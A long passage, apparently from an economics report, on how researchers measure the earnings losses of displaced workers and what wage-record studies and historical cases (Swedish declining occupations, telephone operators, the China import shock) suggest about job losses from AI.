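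The long panels have the same difficulty. Suppose a panel includes 10,000 employed people, a fifth of whom are in the most exposed occupations. If employers displace 2 percent of these exposed workers in a year, the panel has 40 cases from all causes combined. If AI caused a tenth of those, there would be four. Pooling several years helps, but it delays the answer and mixes people who lost their jobs to early chatbots with people who lost them to much more capable systems. The next supplement is due in January 2028, so its published results would be the first to cover most people displaced in 2026.

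### When workers blame AI

One way to avoid exposure scores is to ask workers whether they lost their job to AI. A 2026 national survey did this with 1,000 US workers who had lost a job in the past five years. Workers from computer science occupations, those in cities and those very familiar with AI were more likely to blame AI. Workers who blamed AI were also more likely to have found a new job than those who gave other reasons, and they found one faster.

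This appears to contradict Goldman's finding that technology-displaced workers search for a month longer, but the two studies define the group differently. Goldman's workers came from shrinking occupations, many of them routine. The people who blame AI are disproportionately urban and technically skilled, and would probably find jobs faster than average whatever the reason for their layoff. Without a comparison to similar programmers who lost jobs for other reasons, we can't say that an AI-related job loss does less damage.

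The workers may also be wrong about why they lost their jobs. A laid-off employee rarely sees how the decision was made, and an employer might prefer to blame new technology for cuts caused by falling sales. A customer service agent whose calls gradually went to an outside contractor's chatbot might have heard only that there was not enough work. People who know a lot about AI may notice its role more often, or may just suspect it more often.

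When AI is a rare cause of job loss, workers who wrongly blame it can outnumber those who rightly do, even if the error rate is small. Suppose AI caused 30 of the 1,000 job losses in a survey. If 60 percent of those 30 workers correctly blame AI, and 5 percent of the other 970 wrongly do so, about 66 people blame AI and about 48 of them are mistaken. The average outcome for the 66 would then mostly reflect people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

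Workers can report more reliably on what they saw. Interviewers could ask them whether the employer had started using AI for any of their tasks before the layoff, whether it later hired someone else for the job, and whether they had trained the replacement. These answers would still contain errors, but researchers could check the one about AI use against the employer's records.

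## Wage records and earnings after job loss

Surveys reach too few displaced workers from AI-exposed occupations and rely on people's memory of their old pay. Administrative wage records avoid both problems. Each US state requires most employers to report each employee's quarterly pay so that it can run unemployment insurance. These records cover nearly everyone on a payroll and track workers who change employers within the state. They are also fairly accurate, because the state uses them to calculate employers' taxes and workers' benefits.

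Economists have used wage records for more than thirty years to study whether displaced workers' earnings catch up with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. The standard method comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published the following year. They linked quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's employees to data on each employer's size, industry and location.

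### Finding the displaced workers

Wage records do not show why a job ended. To exclude most people who quit or retired, Jacobson and his co-authors limited their sample to people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Few were old enough to retire, and anyone who left between 1980 and 1986 had at least six years of tenure. Workers with that much tenure seldom quit. A related study of the Pittsburgh area put the quit rate for workers with four or more years of tenure at about 2 percent a year.

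A departure counted as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment the following year was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. When a firm shrinks that much, most departures are the employer's decision and have little to do with individual performance. In a small layoff, managers might pick the least productive workers, whose pay would have stagnated anyway, and a researcher would wrongly blame the layoff for the stagnation.

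The sample had 9,568 people who left their firms, in mass layoffs or otherwise. The comparison group was 14,028 long-tenure workers who stayed with their employers through 1986. The study then compared the two groups' earnings in every quarter, from five years before the job loss to more than six years after it.

### The event-study equation

A simple comparison of averages would be misleading, because the stayers were about five years older and earned over $2,000 a year more to begin with. Jacobson and his co-authors therefore estimated this equation:

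*yᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *γₜ* + *βxᵢₜ* + Σₖ *δₖDᵢₜᵏ* + *εᵢₜ*

- *yᵢₜ* is the earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t*.
- *αᵢ* is the worker effect, a constant for each person. It absorbs everything about the worker that doesn't change, such as talent or early schooling, so someone who always earned $1,000 less than others does not count as having lost $1,000.
- *γₜ* is the time effect, a constant for each calendar quarter. It absorbs recessions and general wage growth.
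- *xᵢₜ* contains age and sex, because pay normally changes with age and does so differently for men and women.
- *Dᵢₜᵏ* equals 1 if quarter *t* comes *k* quarters after worker *i* lost the job, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of *k* are quarters before the loss. For comparison workers it is always 0.
- *δₖ* is the effect of the job loss on earnings *k* quarters later. There is a separate one for each quarter from 20 before the loss to 26 after it.
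- *εᵢₜ* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If *δ₂₀* is −$1,500, displaced workers earn $1,500 less in the last quarter of the fifth year than they would have without the job loss. Their earnings have recovered when *δₖ* returns to zero.

The quarters more than five years before the loss have no *δ* and serve as the baseline. The *δ*s for the quarters just after the baseline period are a check on the method. If they are far from zero, the two groups' earnings were already diverging long before any layoff, which is called a pre-trend, and the later gap might only continue that trend. Jacobson and his co-authors found small gaps five years before the loss. When they added a separate growth trend for each worker, these gaps disappeared and the estimated loss became somewhat larger, so employers had not simply laid off people whose pay was growing slowly.

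The equation uses the same *δₖ* for everyone, whatever year they lost the job. It assumes that three years after a layoff, the effect on earnings was about the same for someone laid off in 1981 as for someone laid off in 1982. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a customer service agent who lost a job in 2026 has to compete with far more capable systems than one who lost a job in 2023. A study of AI would need separate estimates for each year of job loss, and therefore data on many more displaced workers.

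### One worker's path

The table shows the earnings of a hypothetical claims processor who loses a job and a comparison worker who keeps one. The last column is the gap between their earnings minus the $1,000 gap at baseline.

| Quarters since job loss | Displaced worker | Comparison worker | Gap | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 (baseline) | $14,000 | $15,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| −12 | $14,500 | $15,500 | −$1,000 | $0 |
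| −4 | $14,500 | $15,800 | −$1,300 | −$300 |
| −1 | $14,000 | $16,000 | −$2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 1 | $7,000 | $16,100 | −$9,100 | −$8,100 |
| 8 | $12,500 | $16,500 | −$4,000 | −$3,000 |
| 20 | $13,000 | $17,000 | −$4,000 | −$3,000 |

Without the job loss, the displaced worker would presumably have stayed $1,000 behind the comparison worker and earned $16,000 in quarter 20. They earned $13,000, a loss of about 19 percent. The *δₖ* in the equation is roughly the average of the last column over all displaced workers, with thousands of comparison workers instead of one.

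The table also shows why researchers need several years of earnings from before the job loss. This person's pay had already fallen in the last quarter before they left, as might happen if the employer cut overtime. A study that began in that quarter would treat the $2,000 gap as normal and report a loss of $2,000 instead of $3,000. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the losses they found in Pennsylvania would have looked nearly 50 percent smaller with only one year of earlier earnings. The Displaced Worker Supplement, which compares the new job's pay with the lost job's pay, probably understates losses for the same reason.

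### How the comparison group changes the answer

Jacobson and his co-authors also compared displaced workers only with people who kept their jobs at the same firm. The estimated loss after five years fell from $1,500 to $1,200 a quarter, because the earnings of those who stayed had also fallen behind. The larger figure includes the effect of the firm's troubles on everyone who worked there, while the smaller one covers only the additional loss to those who had to leave.

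The choice of comparison group could matter much more with AI. If a bank's new software makes the remaining loan officers less valuable, their pay stagnates and the laid-off officers seem to have lost little by comparison. If the software makes the remaining officers more productive and raises their pay, the same comparison exaggerates how far the laid-off officers have fallen below their old standard of living.

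*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. The main sample included only workers who had claimed unemployment benefits at some point between 2002 and 2014, because the state records age, sex and education only for claimants. All the comparison workers in that sample had been temporarily laid off at least once, which probably made them more like the displaced group. The estimated earnings loss after five years was about 16 percent in this sample and about 23 percent in a broader one that also included people who never claimed.

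Both studies required comparison workers to stay with one employer for years, which makes them an unusually secure group. Suppose similar workers who keep their jobs earn $16,000 a quarter, but a fifth of such workers would normally have left within five years and would now average $12,000. Without the layoff, a displaced worker could then have expected to earn $15,200 on average. If they now earn $13,000, their loss is $2,200, instead of the $3,000 found by comparing them only with workers who stayed. Comparing them only with workers who stayed measures the value of a secure job, while including workers who left comes closer to the average effect of being laid off this year instead of facing the ordinary risk of being laid off later.

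### Whom the method leaves out

The evidence from Pennsylvania supports the focus on mass layoffs. Workers who left firms that were not shrinking much lost about half as much in earnings as those who left in mass layoffs, and their earnings recovered within three to five years. Many of them had presumably quit for better jobs, so counting them all as displaced would have greatly understated the harm from layoffs.

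But the 30 percent threshold excludes many real layoffs. Suppose a call center with 1,000 employees introduces a chatbot and cuts 10 percent of its staff each year for three years. It ends up with 729 people, 27 percent below its peak, so none of its cuts would count as a mass layoff. An employer that abolishes one small department would not qualify either. Lachowska and her co-authors also dropped anyone whose employer had fewer than 50 workers at any time between 2002 and 2007, since a small firm can pass the threshold by losing only a few people.

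The tenure rule, which requires six years with one employer, excludes nearly everyone in their early twenties, the group for whom the payroll evidence of an AI effect is strongest. Relaxing the rule helps only partly. Young workers' pay rises quickly and unevenly, so it is hard to estimate what a particular 24-year-old would have earned five years later had they kept their job, and comparing their later pay with their old pay would badly understate the loss.

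The Pennsylvania sample included only people with some earnings in the state in every calendar year. About 20 percent of the long-tenure workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, so the estimates omit them.

### How large the losses are and how long they last

In Pennsylvania, the earnings of workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs began to fall below the expected level three years before the layoff. Just before the layoff, they were about $1,000 a quarter below that level, in 1987 dollars. Six years after the layoff, they were still $1,500 a quarter below it, a loss equal to 25 percent of the workers' previous earnings. Earnings recovered little after the third year.

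The losses varied with the sector of the new job and the local job market. Displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected six years later, whether or not they had stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. People displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, lost about $700 a quarter more over the long term than people displaced around Philadelphia. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a job market as strong as Philadelphia's throughout Pennsylvania would have reduced the average loss by only 30 percent.

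Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing in the 1980s, so the earnings losses there might have been exceptional. For people who had claimed unemployment benefits, Lachowska and her co-authors compared their results with those of the Pennsylvania study and a Connecticut study by Couch and Placzek.

| State | Period of job loss | Loss at first | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1980s | 66% | 24% after six years |
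| Connecticut | Around the 2001 recession | 49% | 32% after six years |
| Washington | 2008–2010 | 49% | 15% after five years |

The Washington figure is probably lower partly because the comparison workers there had all been through temporary layoffs. Even so, over five years the average Washington claimant lost the equivalent of one year of their previous earnings.

Washington's records include the hours each person worked, which almost no other state's records do, so Lachowska and her co-authors could separate lost hours from lower hourly pay. In the first quarter after the job loss, people worked 217 fewer hours, from a base of 519, which accounted for about three-quarters of their lost earnings. Five years later they were working 14 fewer hours a quarter, or about 3 percent. Their hourly pay was still about 11 percent below that of the comparison group, which accounted for 70 percent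 of the remaining loss.

Most of the lasting damage therefore happened to people who were back at work nearly full time, whom unemployment rates no longer counted.

Moves to lower-paying employers explained only 17 percent of the fall in laid-off workers' hourly pay. To calculate this share, Lachowska and colleagues used other workers' job changes to estimate how much more or less each employer pays the same person. Fewer than a third of the displaced workers ended up with an employer in a lower fifth of the pay ranking than their old one, and the rest typically still earned less than before.

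More than half of the fall came from losing a good match, a pairing of worker and employer that had paid more than would be expected from either alone. The remaining 26 percent is unexplained and might include lost seniority or the stigma of a layoff. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining found that moves to lower-paying firms explained almost the whole loss, so the causes may differ between countries. None of these categories would isolate the effect of a technology that made the worker's occupation less valuable, because that would require knowing the occupation.

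### Differences between countries

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied one research design to matched employer-employee data from seven European countries, so differences in method could not explain the gaps between countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. France and Austria were in between.

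Most of the variation came from whether people found work at all. According to a VoxEU column by the same economists, about 20 percent of laid-off workers in Spain, Portugal and Italy were without a job five years later, compared with 10 percent in France and Austria and 5 percent in Sweden and Denmark. Wage losses varied much less, falling between 5 and 10 percent in most of the countries.

The comparison suggests that the same technology could harm workers much more in some countries than in others. Mild effects found in Denmark, where registers let researchers link workers to their employers' use of AI, might therefore not carry over to a country where one in five displaced workers is still jobless after five years. The design doesn't show which policies or labor market conditions cause the difference, since the Nordic and southern European countries differ in many ways.

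### What an average hides

An average loss of 25 percent could mean that everyone lost a quarter of their pay, or that a quarter of the workers lost everything. An event study can't distinguish these cases because it estimates only the average effect for a group. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the whole distribution of losses, using German social security records for 15,500 people who lost jobs when their workplaces closed between 2000 and 2005.

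For each displaced worker they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar people whose employers stayed open. They first limited the candidates to workers of the same sex, education, broad industry and detailed occupation. Of these they kept the 20 whose earnings over the previous five years had been most similar, and chose weights so that the mix matched the displaced worker's history as closely as possible. The worker's loss in year *t* is then

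lossᵢₜ = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼyⱼₜ* − *yᵢₜ*

where *yᵢₜ* is the displaced worker's earnings, *yⱼₜ* is the earnings of comparison worker *j*, and *wᵢⱼ* is that person's weight in the mix.

One of the workplaces was a heating and air conditioning firm that closed in 2000. By the third year, its 30 workers in the sample had lost an average of 38 percent of their earlier pay. Roughly a third of them had immediate, sharp losses, while many others kept earning about as much as their synthetic controls.

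Losses were similarly uneven across the full sample. Over five years, displaced workers lost an average of 1.26 years' worth of earnings, but the most common loss was only 0.28 years' worth, a little over three months. Nearly a quarter earned more than their synthetic controls. The average was high mainly because a minority had very large losses.

Workers' characteristics are poor predictors of who will lose the most. Women, older workers and workers with little education lost more on average, but losses overlapped widely between groups. Education, age, sex, citizenship, occupation, municipality and the closing firm together explained only 17 percent of the variation in losses. Hanushek and colleagues also used machine learning to predict losses from such characteristics. The tenth of workers predicted to lose the most lost 47 percent of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth with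 the largest losses by the synthetic-control measure lost 83 percent. A program that offered help only to people in certain occupations or age groups would therefore miss many workers who needed it and spend money on many who did not.

Some of the unexplained variation in losses must be noise, because one person's earnings can jump or fall for reasons unrelated to a closure. Hanushek and his co-authors do not claim to measure any individual's loss reliably. But the same characteristics explained about 70 percent of the variation in the synthetic controls' earnings, which suggests that noisy controls are not the main reason these characteristics explain so little of the variation in losses.

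They then compared the quarter of workers with the smallest losses, whom they call adjusters, with the quarter with the largest, whom they call casualties. Over 60 percent of adjusters changed industry immediately, compared with 30 percent of casualties, and nearly all adjusters soon settled with a new employer. Only about 40 percent of casualties had a new employer in the first year. Casualties kept changing jobs and occupations afterwards, so after five years the two groups had switched firms about equally often. These patterns held in 855 pairs that each matched an adjuster with a casualty of the same sex and age group from the same firm and occupation.

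This doesn't show that switching quickly causes recovery, because someone who gets a good offer in another industry will naturally take it. The casualties also include some people who were not badly off, because the records contain no earnings for people who retire, become self-employed or join the civil service, and the study counts them as earning zero.

Job losses from AI could produce a larger share of casualties than plant closures do. When a heating firm closes, other firms still need heating technicians. If AI reduces demand for translators everywhere at once, fewer of them can recover by finding the same work elsewhere.

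### What US wage records lack

Unlike the German records, wage records in most American states do not list workers' occupations, as the US Department of Labor confirmed in late 2024. This is the main obstacle to using them to study AI. Alaska, Indiana, Louisiana and Washington are among the states that require employers to report occupations, and there are proposals to extend the requirement. Employers in Washington began reporting occupations in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, so researchers cannot use the state's wage records to compare the same occupations before and after its release.

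When wage records don't list occupations, a researcher has to rely on the employer's industry. If a bank lays off 300 call center agents and 50 security guards, the records show that 350 people stopped receiving wages from the bank, but not which job each person held. If the agents lose 30 percent of their earnings and the guards lose 10 percent, the study would show an average loss of about 27 percent for banking.

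Most states' wage records also leave out hours, so a fall in quarterly earnings from $15,000 to $7,500 could mean a half-time job at the old hourly rate or a full-time job at half the rate. Washington collects hours because its eligibility rules for unemployment benefits depend on them. Even there, hourly pay calculated from the records can be misleading around a layoff. It jumped by about 8 percent in the quarter of the job loss, probably because severance and unused vacation pay counted as earnings without adding hours.

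Because wage records omit the reason for leaving, researchers can confuse quits with layoffs and can also count departures that never happened. When a company merges or reorganizes, its tax identification number may change, and every employee then appears to have left one firm and joined another. In several years, such changes affected well over 5 percent of employment in Pennsylvania. If Jacobson and colleagues had not corrected for them, false closures would have produced more apparent job changes than real ones.

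Wage records also leave out self-employment. A laid-off illustrator who starts freelancing disappears from the data, whether the freelance work brings in $100,000 or $5,000 a year. In occupations where freelancing is common, such as writing, translation and design, these workers could be a large share of those affected by AI.

A zero in the wage records can mean that a person has no work, has retired, is self-employed or has a job in another state. The estimated earnings loss depends heavily on how researchers treat these zeros. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their jobs, 800 later earn 25 percent less than expected, and 200 no longer appear in the state's records. If the 200 are all jobless, the average loss is 40 percent. If they all moved to other states and earn what they would have earned anyway, it is 20 percent. In a study of people who left Pennsylvania's workforce between 1979 and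 1987 for reasons other than retirement, 60 percent had left the state. Treating every zero as joblessness would therefore exaggerate the harm, but dropping the zeros, as the Pennsylvania study did, leaves out the people who never worked again.

### AI-exposed workers in federal training programs

One set of US records combines occupation with earnings. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds job training for low-income adults and laid-off workers, and local offices report on each participant to the Department of Labor. These reports can include the person's occupations before and after training and the occupation they trained for, linked to their earnings in state wage records.

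Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used these reports for 2012 to 2023 to compare each person who received training with a similar person who received only help with job searching. Both people in a pair had left their programs in the same calendar year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of AI exposure. Within those groups, the researchers matched people of similar age, sex, education, location and benefit status.

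Among people from occupations with above-median exposure, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches in the three quarters after the program. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for people from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter. In a later version of the study with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

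These gains measure the value of training, not how fully workers recovered from losing their jobs. Suppose a worker would have earned $15,000 a quarter without losing their job. If they earn $12,000 after training and a similar untrained person earns $10,530, the return to training is $1,470, but the trained worker is still $3,000 short. The study cannot measure that shortfall because its comparison group also consists of people looking for work, and it has only three quarters of earnings data before the program and three after.

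The trainees were also a selected group, because they had to seek help from a public job center and a caseworker then had to approve them for training. Hyman and his co-authors argue that the caseworker's role makes access to training partly random, and the two groups had similar earlier earnings even though the matching did not use them. But caseworkers may also favor people who seem motivated or likely to find work, and earlier earnings may not reflect those traits.

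The main analysis used about 108,000 of the 1.67 million training records. Only 22 percent of the records had complete occupation codes, and the analysis kept only people with earnings in all six quarters. People with missing occupation codes looked much like the others. The main results describe people who found work, though adding back people who had a quarter with no earnings barely changed the estimated return.

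Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common highly exposed occupations in the sample were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, so the participants are not typical of the workers people have in mind when they worry about AI. The program does not record whether AI contributed to a job loss, and most of the records predate ChatGPT. The main results use a 2018 exposure score that rates how suitable tasks are for machine learning, so for most of the period it probably captures ordinary office automation.

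Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a less hopeful conclusion from over 23 million records of the same program between 2017 and 2023. They measured exposure by how routine an occupation's tasks are, and found that the program rarely moved people into less routine work. Many participants returned to their old field. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programs had the best results.

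Jacobs and Canedy suggest that the wage gains might be partly mean reversion. Someone who normally earns $10,000 a quarter might enroll after a bad spell at $7,000, then return to $10,000 when conditions improve. A comparison of pay before and after the program would wrongly attribute the $3,000 increase to the program. The matched comparison in Hyman and colleagues' study guards against this to the extent that the untrained people's setbacks were equally temporary. But the two groups could differ in this respect, since a caseworker might steer people who need a new occupation toward training, and people who only need a new employer toward job search.

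## Past cases where both the occupation and its workers were tracked

Most US wage records do not list occupations, which makes it hard to compare what happened to an occupation with what happened to the people in it. Economists have made this comparison for a few earlier shocks. Three of the most thorough studies cover shrinking occupations in Sweden after 1985, the mechanization of US telephone exchanges between the world wars, and the growth of Chinese imports after 2000. In Sweden, the average incumbent did much better than the fall in headcount would suggest. In the two American cases, total employment held up or recovered, but many incumbents did not.

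### Large declines and small average losses in Sweden

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed about 877,000 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Government registers recorded their annual earnings until 2013, and the 1985 census classified their occupations into about 1,400 categories.

To identify declining occupations, they compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the BLS career guide, and calculated how US employment in each occupation had changed. They then matched the American occupations to Swedish ones. They counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than 25 percent. Typists, telephone operators and clothing seamstresses all met this test. The declining occupations employed 13 percent of Swedish workers in 1985.

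Swedish jobs were classified with American data because Sweden's later occupation codes had only 172 categories, which often put a shrinking job together with a growing one. The American handbooks separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The declines also carried over to Sweden, where employment in the declining occupations grew by 20 to 40 log points less than in others, leaving it about 18 to 33 percent lower in relative terms.

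The people who had started in those occupations lost far less. Over 28 years they earned 2 to 5 percent less than similar workers in other occupations and were employed for two to six fewer months. The 5 percent estimate compares people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. The 2 percent estimate also accounts for how fast forecasters had expected each occupation to grow, and compares people in similar occupations and industries. The 2 percent estimate is safer, but it uses only the smaller, 20-point difference in employment growth.

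Workers limited their losses mainly by changing occupations. Only 29 percent of the whole sample had the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and starting in a declining occupation lowered the chance of this by 4.5 to 11 percentage points. Registered unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and government retraining for just under a tenth. Among people who were 37 to 48 in 1985, slightly earlier retirement accounted for about half of the lost time.

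Losses were concentrated among the lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation, who lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. If they lost 8 percent when the average loss was 2 percent, the other two-thirds lost almost nothing.

A simple economic model predicts the opposite. Suppose typists can freely become cashiers. The worst typists would also make poor cashiers, or they would have chosen that job to begin with, so they have little to lose by switching. The best typists lose more, because few of them are equally good as cashiers. Edin and colleagues explain their results by adding to the model that some workers lose their jobs involuntarily and that people take longer to find jobs they would be worse at. In this version, the lowest-paid typists lose the most because they struggle to get hired anywhere.

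The small average loss that Edin and colleagues found does not establish their conclusion that most workers coped well. They studied everyone who was in a declining occupation in 1985, including people who left for better jobs before it shrank. If one in ten lost a job and earned 25 percent less for the rest of the period, as in the Pennsylvania layoffs, and nobody else lost anything, the average loss would be 2.5 percent, which is within their range. The Swedish estimates are compatible with severe harm to a minority, but not to most people in the occupation.

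### Telephone operators before and after the dial

Before dial telephones, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 2 percent of the US female workforce, and most were under 26. AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, was then starting to install machines that let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940 about 60 percent of its telephones had dial service.

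Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and local newspapers to date each city's change from manual to mechanical telephone switching. In places of up to 100,000 people, the whole city usually changed over at once, so they could compare 261 cities that had changed by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent soon after a city changed over.

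Nationally, the telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, although nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930. The network was growing, and callers still needed operators for long-distance calls and information. But between 1920 and 1940, the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 92,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from about 42,000 to 110,000.

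Individual telephone operators were difficult to follow because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They linked about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, along with working women of similar age and background who had lived in the same neighborhoods. They then compared the gap in later outcomes between operators and their neighbors in cities that switched to dial service with the same gap in other cities (a difference-in-differences design).

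Existing operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, so roughly a third of the women who would have stayed in the job were no longer in it. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all, and the drop was largest, about 7 points, among those over 25. Those who did work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

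These effects would probably have been larger if more women at the time had expected long careers. Only 41 percent of the women in the linked sample, operators and neighbors together, were working a decade later. The harm fell on the minority who would have kept the job. Observations ten years apart also miss anything that happened in between. In a 1933 survey by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, 51 of 78 displaced operators had jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

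Young women who entered the labor market after the switch to dial telephones fared better. Among all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share who were working was about the same as it would have been without the switch. Restaurant and secretarial jobs grew to replace the lost telephone operating jobs. For women aged 16 to 20, restaurant jobs were the more common replacement, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

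The estimate for later cohorts is imprecise. Dial service removed operator jobs held by about 0.7 percent of all young women, and the margin of error on their employment rate is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The employment rate alone therefore can't quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs, but similar results for larger cities and for women aged 26 to 35 make that unlikely. The wage data are even weaker and could not detect a change of less than about 10 percent.

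Employment of young women did fall after the switch in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest and in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men. New entrants seem to have avoided harm only where other employers would hire them.

### Import competition and the places that recovered

The third case concerns places and industries rather than occupations. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew quickly and many American factories closed. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed workers from 2000 to 2019 using matched employer-employee data from 43 states. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, by how much local industries competed with Chinese imports. To separate China's growth from changes in American demand, they predicted China's exports to the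 United States from its exports to eight other rich countries.

The table scales their estimates to a commuting zone with 100,000 working-age residents in 2000. It compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with one with average exposure.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
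| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 points | About −1 point |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 equals about one in seven of the factory jobs that existed in 2000. A study of total employment would have found a loss in 2010 and more than a full recovery by 2019. But the share of residents with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019, though that difference is not statistically significant. Both can be true because the working-age population of exposed places grew faster than employment.

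Former factory workers who moved into other local work accounted for less than 6 percent of job growth outside manufacturing, or at most 210 of the 3,500 extra jobs in the example. Almost all of the recovery came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first recorded US job. College graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain in employment, and most of the new jobs were in the lowest-paid third.

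The incumbents were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or move to lower-paid work outside manufacturing. They were less likely to take a job in another part of the country, which surprised economists who had expected them to move away. Family ties, government benefits combined with cheaper local housing, or a lack of better places to go could each explain this, but the data do not show which one does. Autor and colleagues describe the incumbents as aging in place while their communities changed. On average, the incumbents never fully recovered their lost earnings.

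Over the full 19 years, most of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered it, mainly white, American-born men without a degree. Existing workers also lost earnings, but someone who broke down the decline into hires and departures might have missed this. This matters for reading today's payroll data, because hiring can fall while existing workers lose earnings.

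The estimates are also relative. If Chinese imports had lowered employment equally in every commuting zone, comparing zones would not reveal it.

### Why jobs and workers fared differently

| | Jobs | Incumbents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish occupations (Edin and colleagues) | 18–33% lower than in other occupations | Earned 2–5% less over 28 years; lowest-paid third, 8–11% less | Not studied |
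| Telephone operators (Feigenbaum and Gross) | Young operators down 50–80% in cities that switched; national count rose until 1930 | 4 points less likely to be working ten years later; over 25, 7 points | No detectable fall in employment |
| Import competition (Autor and colleagues) | Manufacturing down by one in seven; total employment higher by 2019 | More likely to be out of work or in lower-paid work | Took almost all the new jobs, most of them low-paid |

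Speed explains much of the contrast. An employer can shrink without layoffs as long as enough people leave by choice. If *d* is the share of jobs the employer cuts in a year and *a* is the share of workers who would leave anyway, then

share laid off ≥ *d* − *a*

whenever *d* is larger than *a*. In the Swedish sample, 71 percent of workers had left their occupation or stopped working after 28 years, or about 4.3 percent a year if the rate was steady. An occupation that shrinks by a third over the same period loses only 1.4 percent a year. Employers could have managed this, on average, by replacing two out of every three people who left. Some of those exits were themselves responses to the decline, so the calculation is rough, but there was plenty of room to avoid layoffs.

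Telephone companies could not cut staff gradually through turnover, even though up to 40 percent of operators left every year, because they needed a full staff until the day they automated. AT&T expected the machines to replace up to 80 percent of operators in large cities. Because turnover was so high, most of the women affected would soon have left anyway. Factories that closed under import competition had neither gradual decline nor high turnover to limit the harm to workers.

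Retirement protects workers from an occupation's decline when the decline is slow and the workforce is old. Most Swedes in declining occupations who were 49 to 60 in 1985 reached retirement before their occupations had shrunk much.

Openings elsewhere mattered in every case, but they helped only people who could fill them. A 17-year-old in 1930 could train as a typist instead of a telephone operator. In 2012, a 45-year-old machinist's town had new jobs, but nursing and teaching required a degree and restaurant work paid much less. Total employment in the town still recovered. Existing workers' losses depended less on the number of new jobs than on how closely those jobs matched the skills and pay of the jobs that had disappeared.

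### How far the cases apply to AI

AI could affect many more occupations at once than in these past cases. Telephone operators were about 2 percent of working women, and the declining Swedish occupations held 13 percent of workers. The highest BLS category of AI exposure alone contains more than 200 occupations. If an occupation with 2 percent of all workers disappears, the others have to grow by about 2 percent to absorb them. If AI halved employment in occupations that hold 20 percent of workers, the others would have to grow by 12.5 percent.

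AI may also reduce the number of jobs that displaced workers can move into. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators often became typists and secretaries, and many jobs of that kind are now among the most exposed to AI. The Swedish method compares workers in declining occupations with workers in other occupations, so it would understate losses if AI hurt both groups. When Edin and colleagues removed comparison occupations closely related to declining ones, their estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent. AI might leave few unaffected occupations to use for comparison.

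The pace of AI is harder to judge from these cases. Feigenbaum and Gross argued in 2024 that dial service replaced operators more abruptly than new technology would replace most workers today. That was true within a city, but preparing one exchange took two to three years, and AT&T did not finish converting its network until 1978. In a separate paper, they attribute the delay to the many links between call switching and the rest of the business, which forced AT&T to reorganize before it could automate even a narrow task. Companies adopting AI face similar obstacles, but they don't have to install new equipment in every customer's home, and an AI system that can also do the surrounding tasks would remove some of the links that slowed AT&T.

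If AI adoption is gradual, the Swedish results offer some reassurance to people who already have jobs. But Edin and colleagues caution that machine learning could replace occupations faster than in the past and could reach highly skilled professions, which earlier declines mostly spared and whose members have invested years in specialized training. They also note that the lowest earners suffered considerable losses even in Sweden, where unions and retraining programs help people change jobs.

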